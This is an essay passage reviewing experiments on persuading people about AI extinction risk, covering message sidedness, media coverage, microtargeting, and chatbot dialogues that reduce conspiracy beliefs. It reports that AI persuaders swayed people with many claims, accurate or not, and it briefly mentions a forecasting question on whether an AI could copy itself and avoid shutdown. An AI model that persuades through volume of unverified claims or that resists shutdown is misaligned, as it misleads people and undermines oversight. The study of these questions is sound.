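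### What happens when a text includes the objections

In the first round, Grace and Young showed people counterarguments as well as arguments, and the arguments seemed to backfire. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about once in 80 tries. Many of those who lowered their estimates still said they found the argument fairly compelling. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, estimates went up on average.

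The counterarguments were short and sometimes memorable. In the published list, one counterargument to the second species argument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. One under "large impacts" is that the same reasoning might imply we should never leave the house, since small actions can have large effects too. The list includes no replies to the counterarguments. A participant new to the subject would have read a few sentences of argument and then one or more reasons to reject it.

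Communication researchers call a message one-sided if it gives only the case for its conclusion and two-sided if it also gives opposing arguments, whether it refutes them or just mentions them. In *Testing a model of message sidedness*, Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) compared one-sided messages with both kinds of two-sided message, using 17 messages. Those that refuted the opposing arguments were the most persuasive, one-sided messages came next, and those that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them came last.

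Daniel O'Keefe, who studies persuasion, later combined the results of many such experiments, which he summarises in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). In 42 studies, refuting objections made a message more persuasive than ignoring them, with an average correlation of 0.08. In 65 studies, mentioning objections without refuting them made a message less persuasive than ignoring them, with an average correlation of −0.05. If half of all readers are persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 means that about 54 per cent of those who read the refuting version are persuaded, compared with 46 per cent of those who read the one-sided version. On the same assumption, the share persuaded is about 5 percentage points lower for a message that mentions objections without refuting them than for a one-sided message.

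These are averages, and an advocate can't rely on them in any one case. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) analysed all 107 studies together and got an average of −0.002, as one would expect, because the two opposite effects cancel out almost exactly. But they calculated that the results of similar future studies should fall between −0.277 and 0.273. Some of that spread comes from mixing refuted and unrefuted objections, but the rest probably remains when researchers compare similar studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken also looked at subsets of studies that shared one feature of the message or audience, across all the kinds of message choice they reviewed. In 90 of 93 subsets, the expected range still included both positive and negative effects.

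The AI Impacts result is therefore in the same direction as earlier research, but the effect is much larger. About the same share of people went up with counterarguments (7 of 40, or about 18 per cent) as in the main round without them (20 per cent), but 53 per cent went down with them, compared with 15 per cent without. A correlation of −0.05 would suggest a much smaller difference. Perhaps unanswered objections do more damage when the subject is new to readers, who have no replies of their own, or the first 40 people may have been unusual. Grace and Young compared rounds of the poll and did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds could also have contributed.

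A reader suggested following each counterargument with a response, and O'Keefe's figures at least weakly support that advice. Yudkowsky's list of replies to various mistaken hopes already takes roughly this form. Grace and Young instead removed the objections, which is simpler but serves a different purpose. They had written their list to lay out the reasoning, and readers need to know what critics say about an argument to judge it. The 21 people who lowered their estimates may have ended up with a more accurate view.

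O'Keefe's review also offers some support for the kind of explicit text that Chalmers wanted. On average, messages that stated their conclusion were more persuasive than messages that left it to the reader (a correlation of about 0.10 in 17 studies), and messages that spelled out their supporting arguments were more persuasive than less complete ones (about 0.14 in 18 studies). Naming the sources of the evidence also helped a little. Some of these messages were advertisements, which are very different from Erhardt's sixteen steps, but the experiments give no support to the worry that precision puts people off or that explicit premises give them too much to disagree with.

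Of the 30 choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, only two had an expected range entirely above zero. One was using more evidence instead of less, with an average correlation of 0.225. This is encouraging for anyone making a cumulative case, provided they add evidence rather than claims that themselves need evidence. All these figures compare two versions of a message and don't measure whether either version persuades many people, so a better-designed argument for AI extinction risk might still leave most readers' views unchanged.

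### What AI researchers prefer to read

Machine-learning researchers are a harder audience in some ways, because they know the technology and many have already decided what they think of the argument. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, asked about 28 of them to go through eight introductions to AI safety. All had recently published at one of three large machine-learning conferences. They rated how much they liked each piece, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was, on scales from 1 to 7. Taking the three ratings together, they preferred the pieces in this order:

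1. "More Is Different for AI", the introduction and first three posts of a series by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt
2. Gates's own talk about interviewing AI researchers
3. Sam Bowman on why people who work on language models should engage with safety
4. John Schulman on frequent arguments about alignment
5. Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research
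7. Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning
8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI

The most detailed candidate for a standard argument therefore ranked last, at least as a talk. Gates and Burns admired the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, and knew that many people already worried about AI did too. But the researchers preferred technical pieces to philosophical ones, and pieces by people in their own field. In written comments, several said they disliked the focus on existential risk or on fears, or asked for empirical evidence instead of speculation.

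Gates and Burns did not ask whether anybody changed their mind, so their results don't show that advocates should send researchers Steinhardt's posts. At least one reader decided to do so anyway. Several commenters on Gates and Burns's post noticed that Steinhardt spends little time on AI risk in those posts, and one guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before. Readers can rate a text highly for agreement because it contains nothing they dispute, and the text about music in the AI Impacts poll scored well for compellingness for much the same reason.

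The ranking is also uncertain. One reader calculated that the gap in liking between Steinhardt (5.7) and Gates (5.4) could easily be chance. Everyone received the pieces in the same order, with Carlsmith's talk fourth and Gates's piece seventh, so the earlier pieces may have affected how people judged the later ones. The researchers also knew who had written each piece. A commenter suggested swapping the names, to see whether researchers would still call Cotra's essay speculative if they thought a leading figure in their own field had written it. Until someone runs that experiment, we can't tell how much of Carlsmith's poor result is due to his argument and how much to his being a philosopher. Field's later reading experiment did measure changes of mind, but it was too small to help here.

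### Articles and videos for the public

Ordinary news coverage seems to change readers' minds more than a short argument does. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, tested the effect of coverage in December 2022 and April 2023. In the first study, 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

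The second study tested seven items, each on 50 Americans, and all seven raised the average. The largest rise, 11 points, came from an article by Yudkowsky calling for AI development to be shut down, which *TIME* had just published. Television interviews with Russell and with the psychologist Gary Marcus each added about 9 points, and videos from the *Economist* and Fox News each added about 8. A Fox News article and another *TIME* article each added only about 4. Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, co-wrote the second *TIME* article, which suggests that the organisation did not design the test to favour its own work.

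The Observatory thinks that trusted outlets persuade people better, and some of the evidence supports this. More than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in *TIME*, CNN, CNBC or *The Economist*, compared with under 60 per cent for Fox News, and the two Fox items did worst on some measures. But one of the two *TIME* articles moved the average almost three times as far as the other, though with 50 readers each, part of that difference may be chance. In some groups, including CNN's, the median moved much less than the average, which suggests that much of the rise came from a few people with very high answers.

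These rises are several times larger than the 1.3 points in the AI Impacts poll. A full article or an interview with a known expert may persuade better than a paragraph on a survey page. The Observatory also asked about extinction within a century, while AI Impacts included disempowerment and set no time limit. The most important difference may be that the Observatory had no control group. It gave every group something about the dangers of AI and asked everyone the same questions before and after. Some participants will have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. A group that watched a video on an unrelated subject would have shown how much people's answers rise without any argument.

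The Observatory's other main measure has the same weakness. The Observatory asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and checked whether they moved AI up the list or added it after seeing the item. Depending on the item, between 26 and 64 per cent did so in the first study, and between about 30 and 52 per cent in the second. But anyone who has just watched an interview about AI wiping out humanity will have AI in mind when answering, so it is surprising how many people did not change their lists in this way.

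The question works better as a measure of what people think of unprompted. The Existential Risk Observatory counts people as aware of the risk if they name AI, robots or computers, but not if they say only "technology". Before seeing any material, about 7 per cent of participants met this standard in December 2022 and about 12 per cent in April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The Observatory called this growth of 178 per cent, but it is 78 per cent. Both figures are now out of date, since by October 2026 a third of Americans told pollsters that they saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. Readers today may learn very little from an article that was informative in 2023.

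Shorter texts for the public can still get a strong reaction. Noah Wilson ran a pilot study in which people read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 per cent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 per cent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson based the explainer on Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a huge company and must hire adults to run it, but cannot tell the honest ones from the schemers. Cotra used the analogy in the essay that ranked seventh of eight among machine-learning researchers. An analogy that helps newcomers may seem irrelevant to specialists, although the two studies measured different things.

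### Extinction or everyday harms?

Some critics also object that extinction stories draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people. It is by far the largest of these studies, and they registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Those who saw the catastrophic headlines did not become less worried about present harms such as biased systems.

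This removes one objection to writing about extinction, at least for brief exposure to headlines. Years of coverage could still affect what newspapers print or what legislators have time for, which an experiment on individual readers would not detect. Hoes and Gilardi also found that people were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. This may be the bigger problem for advocates, because a text about extinction starts with the danger its readers care about less.

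Some campaigners have concluded that they should start with harms other than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction messages have failed to produce sustained action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, which they say raise more concern about AI.

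That may well be good advice for building a movement. It is weaker evidence about how to persuade people of extinction risk, because someone can become very worried about AI and jobs without changing their mind about whether AI will kill everyone. The first worry may sometimes lead to the second, but a rise in general concern would not show that. Anyone testing such messages would have to ask about extinction separately, preferably some weeks later.

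The same problem affects claims about the effect of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sales and reviews are weak evidence that the book changed minds, because many buyers may have been worried already and most of the prominent reviewers already had views on AI risk. To measure its effect, someone would have to give it to people chosen at random, give a different book to a similar group, and compare their views some months later. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article is the closest text to the book that the Observatory has tested. The average estimate among its 50 readers rose by 11 points, but the Observatory measured only their immediate reaction.

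## Does fitting a message to the audience make it more persuasive?

If one text leaves most readers' views unchanged, an advocate could write several and give each to the people it suits. A churchgoer might get an argument about duties to future generations, and an engineer one about failed safety tests. People call this personalisation, but they also use the word for answering an objection that someone has raised. Suppose a conservative engineer says that AGI is a century away. Fitting the message to her profile means using whatever tends to persuade conservatives or engineers, while answering her objection means talking about timing. Separate experiments have tested conversations that answer objections. The results on profiles seem to conflict because the studies compared the fitted message with different things.

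### Health messages

*Does tailoring matter?* (2007) combines 57 studies of printed health material, with 58,454 participants. The average correlation between receiving tailored material and changing behaviour was 0.074, close to the 0.08 that O'Keefe found for refuting objections. The size of the effect depended on what the comparison group received.

Reviews of exercise messages also find a benefit, but its size depends on the comparison. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* (Latimer, Brawley and Bassett, 2010) covered 12 studies of tailoring for healthy adults. In 10 of them, tailored messages led to more physical activity than a control message. *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* (Hao, Goetze and colleagues, 2023) pooled 18 studies of people with or at risk of long-term conditions such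 as diabetes. Tailored messages raised activity by 0.29 standard deviations compared with sending nothing, but by only 0.16 compared with general information. So a good part of the apparent benefit of tailoring may come from sending people any message at all.

Tailored health messages also draw on more than demographics. All 12 studies in the review by Latimer and colleagues fitted the message to how ready a person was to start exercising, and Hao and colleagues included messages fitted to what kept a person from exercising. Telling someone with no free evenings how to exercise at lunchtime comes close to answering an objection. These figures may therefore overestimate the effect of messages fitted only to age or political party.

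### Political advertisements

In 2022, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested political targeting in two steps, according to MIT News' *Study*. They first showed more than 23,000 people one of many video advertisements for a US immigration bill or a universal basic income, or gave them only basic information about the policy. They used a machine-learning model to identify, from people's answers, which advertisement suited which kind of person. In the second step, they showed more than 5,000 participants the advertisement that had done best overall, one chosen at random, or the one the model matched to them.

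According to *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023), the targeted advertisements were roughly 70 per cent more persuasive than the best single message and 200 per cent more persuasive than an arbitrary one. If an arbitrary advertisement moved opinion by 1 point, the best single one would move it by about 1.8 and the targeted ones by 3. So a campaign could gain a good deal by testing its messages and sending everyone the most persuasive one, and many already test theirs. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people.

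Tappin's result has two limits. Choosing the advertisement by several characteristics worked no better than choosing it by one, such as party. And when the advertisements touched on several issues, targeting did no better than showing everyone the best single message.

### Messages written by GPT-4

A language model can write a new message for each reader, but its predictions about what will persuade them may be wrong. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested such messages on 8,587 Americans, who first reported ten personal attributes, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four political issues. Some messages used between one and nine of the reader's real attributes, some used attributes the reader did not have, and some used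 no information about the reader. A control group read no message.

Messages fitted to the reader moved opinion by 4.8 points on average, messages written without information about the reader by 6.2, and messages fitted to the wrong attributes by 3.1. The effect of the fitted messages did not differ significantly from that of either alternative. On sanctions against China, they did clearly worse than the messages written without information (7.3 points against 11.9). Using nine attributes worked no better than using one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or may reduce each group to its most common opinion and so write in stereotypes.

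That is weaker evidence against fitting than it may seem. The p-value for the overall comparison implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the true effect of fitting could range from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of almost 1. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their experiment does not rule out that AI can make messages more persuasive by personalising them. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports a similar outcome from two further experiments. Messages from an AI shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither fitting them to the reader nor letting the reader talk with the AI worked demonstrably better than one generic message.

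The effect was larger in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), in which 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents had personal information about them. Compared with debating an uninformed person, debating an informed GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.7 per cent. GPT-4 without the information raised them by 21.3 per cent, which could easily be chance. If someone had an even chance of reaching a given level of agreement after debating an uninformed person, the chance would be about 65 per cent with the informed GPT-4 and 55 per cent with the uninformed one. Human debaters showed no clear benefit from having the information, which is discouraging for advocates who hope to tailor their arguments without AI.

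Both figures compare GPT-4 with a human opponent, so neither is the gain from personal information alone. Dividing one set of odds by the other gives a gain of about 50 per cent, but the estimates are imprecise. The range for GPT-4 with personal information is 26 to 161 per cent.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had more than ninety times as many participants. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with a margin of error of about 0.2, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Since an average conversation moved opinion by about 9 points, knowing the person added roughly a twentieth. Other changes did more:

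| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising | 0.4 |
| Using a model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word text | 2.9 to 3.6 |

One of the personalisation methods gave the AI the person's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation of it, which is much more than a profile, but it still added less than a point. The AI without this information could also find out people's objections during the conversation, so the experiment measured only the benefit of knowing them beforehand, not the benefit of answering them.

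### How the comparison changes the answer

Suppose an advocate has three messages about AI and an audience that is half religious and half not. The table uses invented figures to show by how many points each message raises concern.

| Message | Religious | Not religious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI may escape human control | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| People have a duty to protect creation | 4 | 0 | 2 |
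| Engineers do not understand what they build | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The advocate sends religious people the message about creation and everyone else the one about engineers, and concern rises by 4 points in both groups. How much fitting seems to add depends on what a researcher compares this with. Sending each group the other's message raises concern by an average of 1 point, so fitting seems to add 3. Sending a message picked at random raises it by 3 points, so fitting adds only 1. Sending everyone the message about control raises it by 4 points, so fitting adds nothing.

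Fitting beats the best single message only when different messages work best on different groups. If the message about control raised concern by only 2 points among people who are not religious, no single message would average more than 3, and fitting would keep its one-point advantage. Groups probably differed in which advertisements for the immigration bill and the basic income worked best on them, and Tappin's team had the data to discover this. Hackenburg and Margetts had no such data. They call the text GPT-4 wrote without information about the reader the "best message", but they had not tested it against others, so fitting failed even against a weaker standard than Tappin's.

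*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* reports four studies of advertisements fitted to people's personalities. It estimates that a perfect match would win over about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 than a typical mismatch, which is the comparison most favourable to personalisation. The estimate is based on how persuasive people found an advertisement on a five-point scale. Such ratings may be a poor guide to whether people changed their minds, since the text about music in the AI Impacts poll scored well on a similar question without raising concern much. Vaid, Peters and colleagues also found that personalised messages from ChatGPT had more influence than non-personalised ones, in four studies with 1,788 people covering consumer products as well as political appeals.

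The difference between texts and conversations explains less than one might expect. Hackenburg and Margetts thought in 2024 that personalisation might help more in a dialogue, but the large British study used dialogues and still found a small gain of 0.43 points. Their experiment did not rule out a gain of that size, so the two results are compatible. The debate result is the hardest to reconcile with the others, but it was estimated from 150 debates per condition and could well shrink in a larger study.

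### When the wrong people see the message

An advocate can't always control who sees a message fitted to one audience. Druckman describes experiments by Flores and Coppock in which Spanish-language advertisements raised support for a candidate among bilingual people but lowered it among people who spoke only English. Hersh and Schaffner found that appeals to groups such as born-again Christians did little to win over members and clearly put off people outside the group. Anyone can share a post online, so an AI safety group that writes separate versions for churches and trade unions should expect each to reach people it wasn't written for.

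Choosing arguments to suit a group's values, without naming the group, avoids some of this risk, but the evidence that it persuades people is mixed. Druckman cites an experiment in which conservatives became more supportive of environmental laws after reading about purity and sanctity, and another in which religious and economic arguments for climate policy had no such effect. In the British study, the AI was less persuasive when told to reframe its case in moral terms than when told simply to be as persuasive as it could.

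### How much of this applies to AI risk?

Exercise messages mostly address people who already know that exercise is good for them, so a leaflet's success in getting willing people to walk more is poor evidence about how to change the mind of someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone.

Party politics is a closer comparison, but targeting depends on groups responding differently, and on AI risk they may not. In the Politico poll, the same share of Americans on the left and the right said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. The YouGov figures show a wider gap in worry, but an advocate who assumed that liberals are worried and conservatives are not would still be wrong about roughly two people in five on each side. The gap has also reversed since 2023, when conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals, so a profile based on that year's figures would soon have been out of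 date.

Occupation may be no better a guide. On all nine statements in Field's survey, the average answers of academics and people in industry were less than half a point apart on a five-point scale. Gates and Burns found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical introductions to philosophical ones, but didn't ask which ones changed their minds. Hackenburg and Margetts found that people aged 46 or older responded more to fitted messages than younger people did, but found no such difference by gender, education, party, religion or political engagement. The age difference could be due to chance, because six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time even if there were no real differences.

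Druckman reports that Republicans were more certain that humans are warming the planet when they read about profits from green technology than when they read about regulation. The proposed remedy apparently changed how readily they believed in the problem. MIRI's essay and book both call for governments to halt AI development, and some readers may resist the argument because they dislike that remedy. A researcher could test this by giving conservatives the same case for extinction risk with different policies at the end.

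Any such test should include a weak standard text and the best one, with the best identified by experiment. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that young, highly political campaign staff mistake what persuades them for what persuades swing voters. People who have spent years on AI risk could easily make the same mistake.

The test would also have to be large. If people's estimates of extinction risk have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 9,800 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point advantage for fitted messages. Asking for estimates before and after reading could cut that to a few thousand. AI Impacts had only about 45 readers for each text, before dividing them by party, religion or age.

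## Does answering a person's own objections change their mind?

The best evidence that answering a person's own objections changes their mind comes from research on people who believe in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that people who believe the same theory often rely on different evidence, so a general rebuttal misses the points that matter to each of them. Yudkowsky had said much the same about AI sceptics. This explanation is simpler than the one many psychologists held, that facts could hardly move conspiracy believers because their beliefs met a need, such as the wish to feel in control.

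### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The experiment went like this:

1. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a short statement, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Anyone below 50 went no further.
3. Most of the remaining participants in the first study had a three-round conversation with the AI, which knew their reasons and tried to refute them. The others, the control group, talked to it about something unrelated. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.
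4. After about eight minutes of conversation, participants rated the statement again.
5. Those in the first study rated it once more after ten days and after two months.

In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. The conversations reduced belief by about a fifth, and the effect had not noticeably faded after two months. The drop was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to them. In the first study, 27 per cent of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, so nearly three-quarters still leaned towards believing it.

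The exact figures need some caution because the journal *Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern about it in 2026. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that Costello and his co-authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and his colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and they still report a reduction of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

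Another possible problem is that simply being asked to think about a belief may make people less certain of it. A report on Brewminate describes research in which people softened their conspiracy beliefs after reflecting on them, with or without a chatbot. But reflection can't explain much of the original result, because the control group had also written out their reasons, and their belief fell by only 1 per cent in the first study and 3 per cent in the second.

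### What does the work?

An AI that answers someone's reasons may persuade them through its facts, its attention or its manner. *Just the facts* reports an experiment that tried to separate these effects by testing eight versions of the conversation with a total of 1,297 people. The AI still reduced belief when it announced that it wanted to change people's minds, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. It had no effect when it tried to persuade people without giving any evidence against their theory, so discussing someone's own belief is not enough without facts.

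The speaker's identity seems to matter less, provided the listener doesn't suspect bias. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the dialogues still reduced these beliefs when participants thought the AI was a person. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot persuaded people less in conversations about economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. A sceptic who thinks AI safety groups have an agenda may discount their answers in the same way.

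Facts also seem to explain why AI now persuades better than people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included world champions of competitive debating, who helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win cash bonuses.

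| Who argued for the policy | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 14 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place, but they still lost to it. The AI's advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with those limits and about 37 without them. Across the different kinds of human and AI persuader, the number of checkable claims correlated closely with how far people's views shifted.

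Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Each claim may persuade a little by itself, people may take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, or more claims may make it more likely that a listener hears the one that matters to them. The third reason would fit the theory of sticking points very well, but it would also mean that a speaker need not find the sticking point first, since they could address it by chance just by making enough claims. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

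The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, either. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and people could hardly tell when the other side was making things up. The conspiracy experiments are more reassuring about accuracy. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI's claims as true and none as false. Even so, a successful conversation is not evidence that the speaker was right.

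Most of the effect on policy opinions also wore off. Among people who answered again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, a remainder that could easily be due to chance. Costello and colleagues' follow-up lasted only two months, so we don't know whether belief in conspiracy theories would have returned in the same way. An advocate who persuades someone in one conversation will probably need to talk to them again.

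### Doorstep conversations

By contrast, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in 2016 on a field experiment in Miami in which doorstep conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The canvassers listened without criticising what voters said and, instead of reciting facts, asked them to recall a time when somebody had judged them for being different.

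Kalla and Broockman later tested which part of the method mattered, in experiments where 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. Arguments alone about unauthorised immigrants did not change voters' attitudes, but otherwise identical conversations did if the canvasser and the voter also exchanged personal stories without judging each other. The change was small, about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile, but it lasted at least four months.

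These results are compatible with the experiments on conspiracy theories, because the two sets of studies measured different things. Prejudice is partly a feeling about a group of people, and a story can change that feeling without giving any new evidence. Whether an AI would kill everyone is a question about what will happen. Stories also gave no clear advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' text conversations. In most conversations with a human persuader, the persuader reported relying more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts. These persuaders changed minds no more than those who relied on facts, but persuaders chose their own methods, so this is weaker evidence than Kalla and Broockman's experiment.

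Listening without judgment may still help with some AI sceptics. If someone's hopes for AGI are the main reason they believe we can always turn AIs off, an advocate may first have to talk about those hopes.

### Is a conversation better than a good text?

In all these experiments, the comparison group received no arguments. The results therefore show that a conversation can change people's minds, but not whether it works better than a standard written argument. A few researchers have compared the two, and their results differ.

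| Subject | What the text contained | Did conversation do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories about two shootings | 15 facts about the event, with sources | Yes, five to seven times the effect |
| Vaccinating children against HPV | Official health information | No, and only the text still had an effect after 45 days |
| Genetically modified food | Arguments that answered the most common objections | No sign that it did |

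New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes the work on the shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 participants all held conspiratorial beliefs about one of the two events. A conversation of at least five rounds reduced their confidence by about 7 points more than a chat about cats and dogs, so the fact sheet must have had an effect of only about 1 point.

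In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied 1,297 parents whose children had not received the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers, or who weren't sure whether they had. A week before the experiment, the parents rated their reasons for not vaccinating. Some parents then talked to a chatbot that was given their top reason and tried to persuade them to vaccinate, while others read a government text of about 600 words. Compared with no message, the text raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations and the standard chatbot raised it by 0.48. A version of the chatbot that kept its messages short and chatty raised it by 0.33.

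The two chatbot groups also had more dropouts. Of the parents who began the survey session, 72 in those groups left before giving a final answer, compared with 9 in the group that read the text. Reading a fixed text takes less effort than having a conversation, and people who find the subject unwelcome may put up with it for longer.

In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues gave some people all the arguments and rebuttals about genetically modified food at once, and let others pick the relevant ones in a chatbot. Both groups became much more positive about the food than people who read only that scientists agree it is safe. Answering objections helped, but readers could find the answers they needed in a list just as well as in a chat.

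The difference may be due largely to what each text contained. The fact sheet gave general information about the shootings, while the text on modified food answered people's usual objections. The number of different objections probably matters too. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that between 31 and 60 per cent of the claims people gave in support of such theories, depending on the theory, came from only one participant, so no writer could anticipate them all. Parents have fewer different worries about a vaccine, and health agencies have had years to learn what they are.

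AI risk is somewhere between the two. Sceptics' objections vary a lot, but most fall into a few groups, so a text could answer many of them and would mainly miss the unusual ones.

Another possible explanation is the amount of information, since a chatbot can give much more over five rounds than a sheet with 15 facts. The difference was smaller in the HPV experiment, where the standard chatbot wrote about 820 words on average and the text had about 600. If people are persuaded mostly by the number of facts, some of the apparent benefit of answering them individually may come from the length of the answers. A fair test would give both groups about the same amount to read.

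### When sceptics and worried experts argue about AI

The closest research to these conversations that deals with AI risk itself comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and why they disagree. In the summer of 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They discussed their forecasts in teams for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, and the AI experts' was 3 per cent.

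One possible reason was that the two groups had not understood each other. FRI therefore brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them work on it for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The worried participants were all experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median superforecaster spent about 80 hours and the median expert 31. Participants read each other's arguments, met people from the other side, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

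At the end of the project, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), presents the project as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

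The participants did find some specific questions behind their disagreement. One of the best that could be settled by 2030 was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would be expected to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. Even this question was hard to define precisely. One reader of the institute's summary asked whether a criterion required only that surviving copies could restart one that somebody had switched off, or that the AI could break into secure computing clusters, which the reader thought much harder.

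Most of the disagreement therefore concerned what would happen after 2030. If two people expect nearly the same things by 2030 but disagree completely about 2100, events before 2030 will do little to show who is right. The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried participants thought building something more capable than people was dangerous in itself.

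The sceptics and the worried group were much closer over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. When FRI asked about that period and counted huge falls in population or very low well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40. These sceptics mostly doubted that extinction or something close to it would come soon, so an advocate would have wasted time trying to convince them that AI could ever be dangerous.

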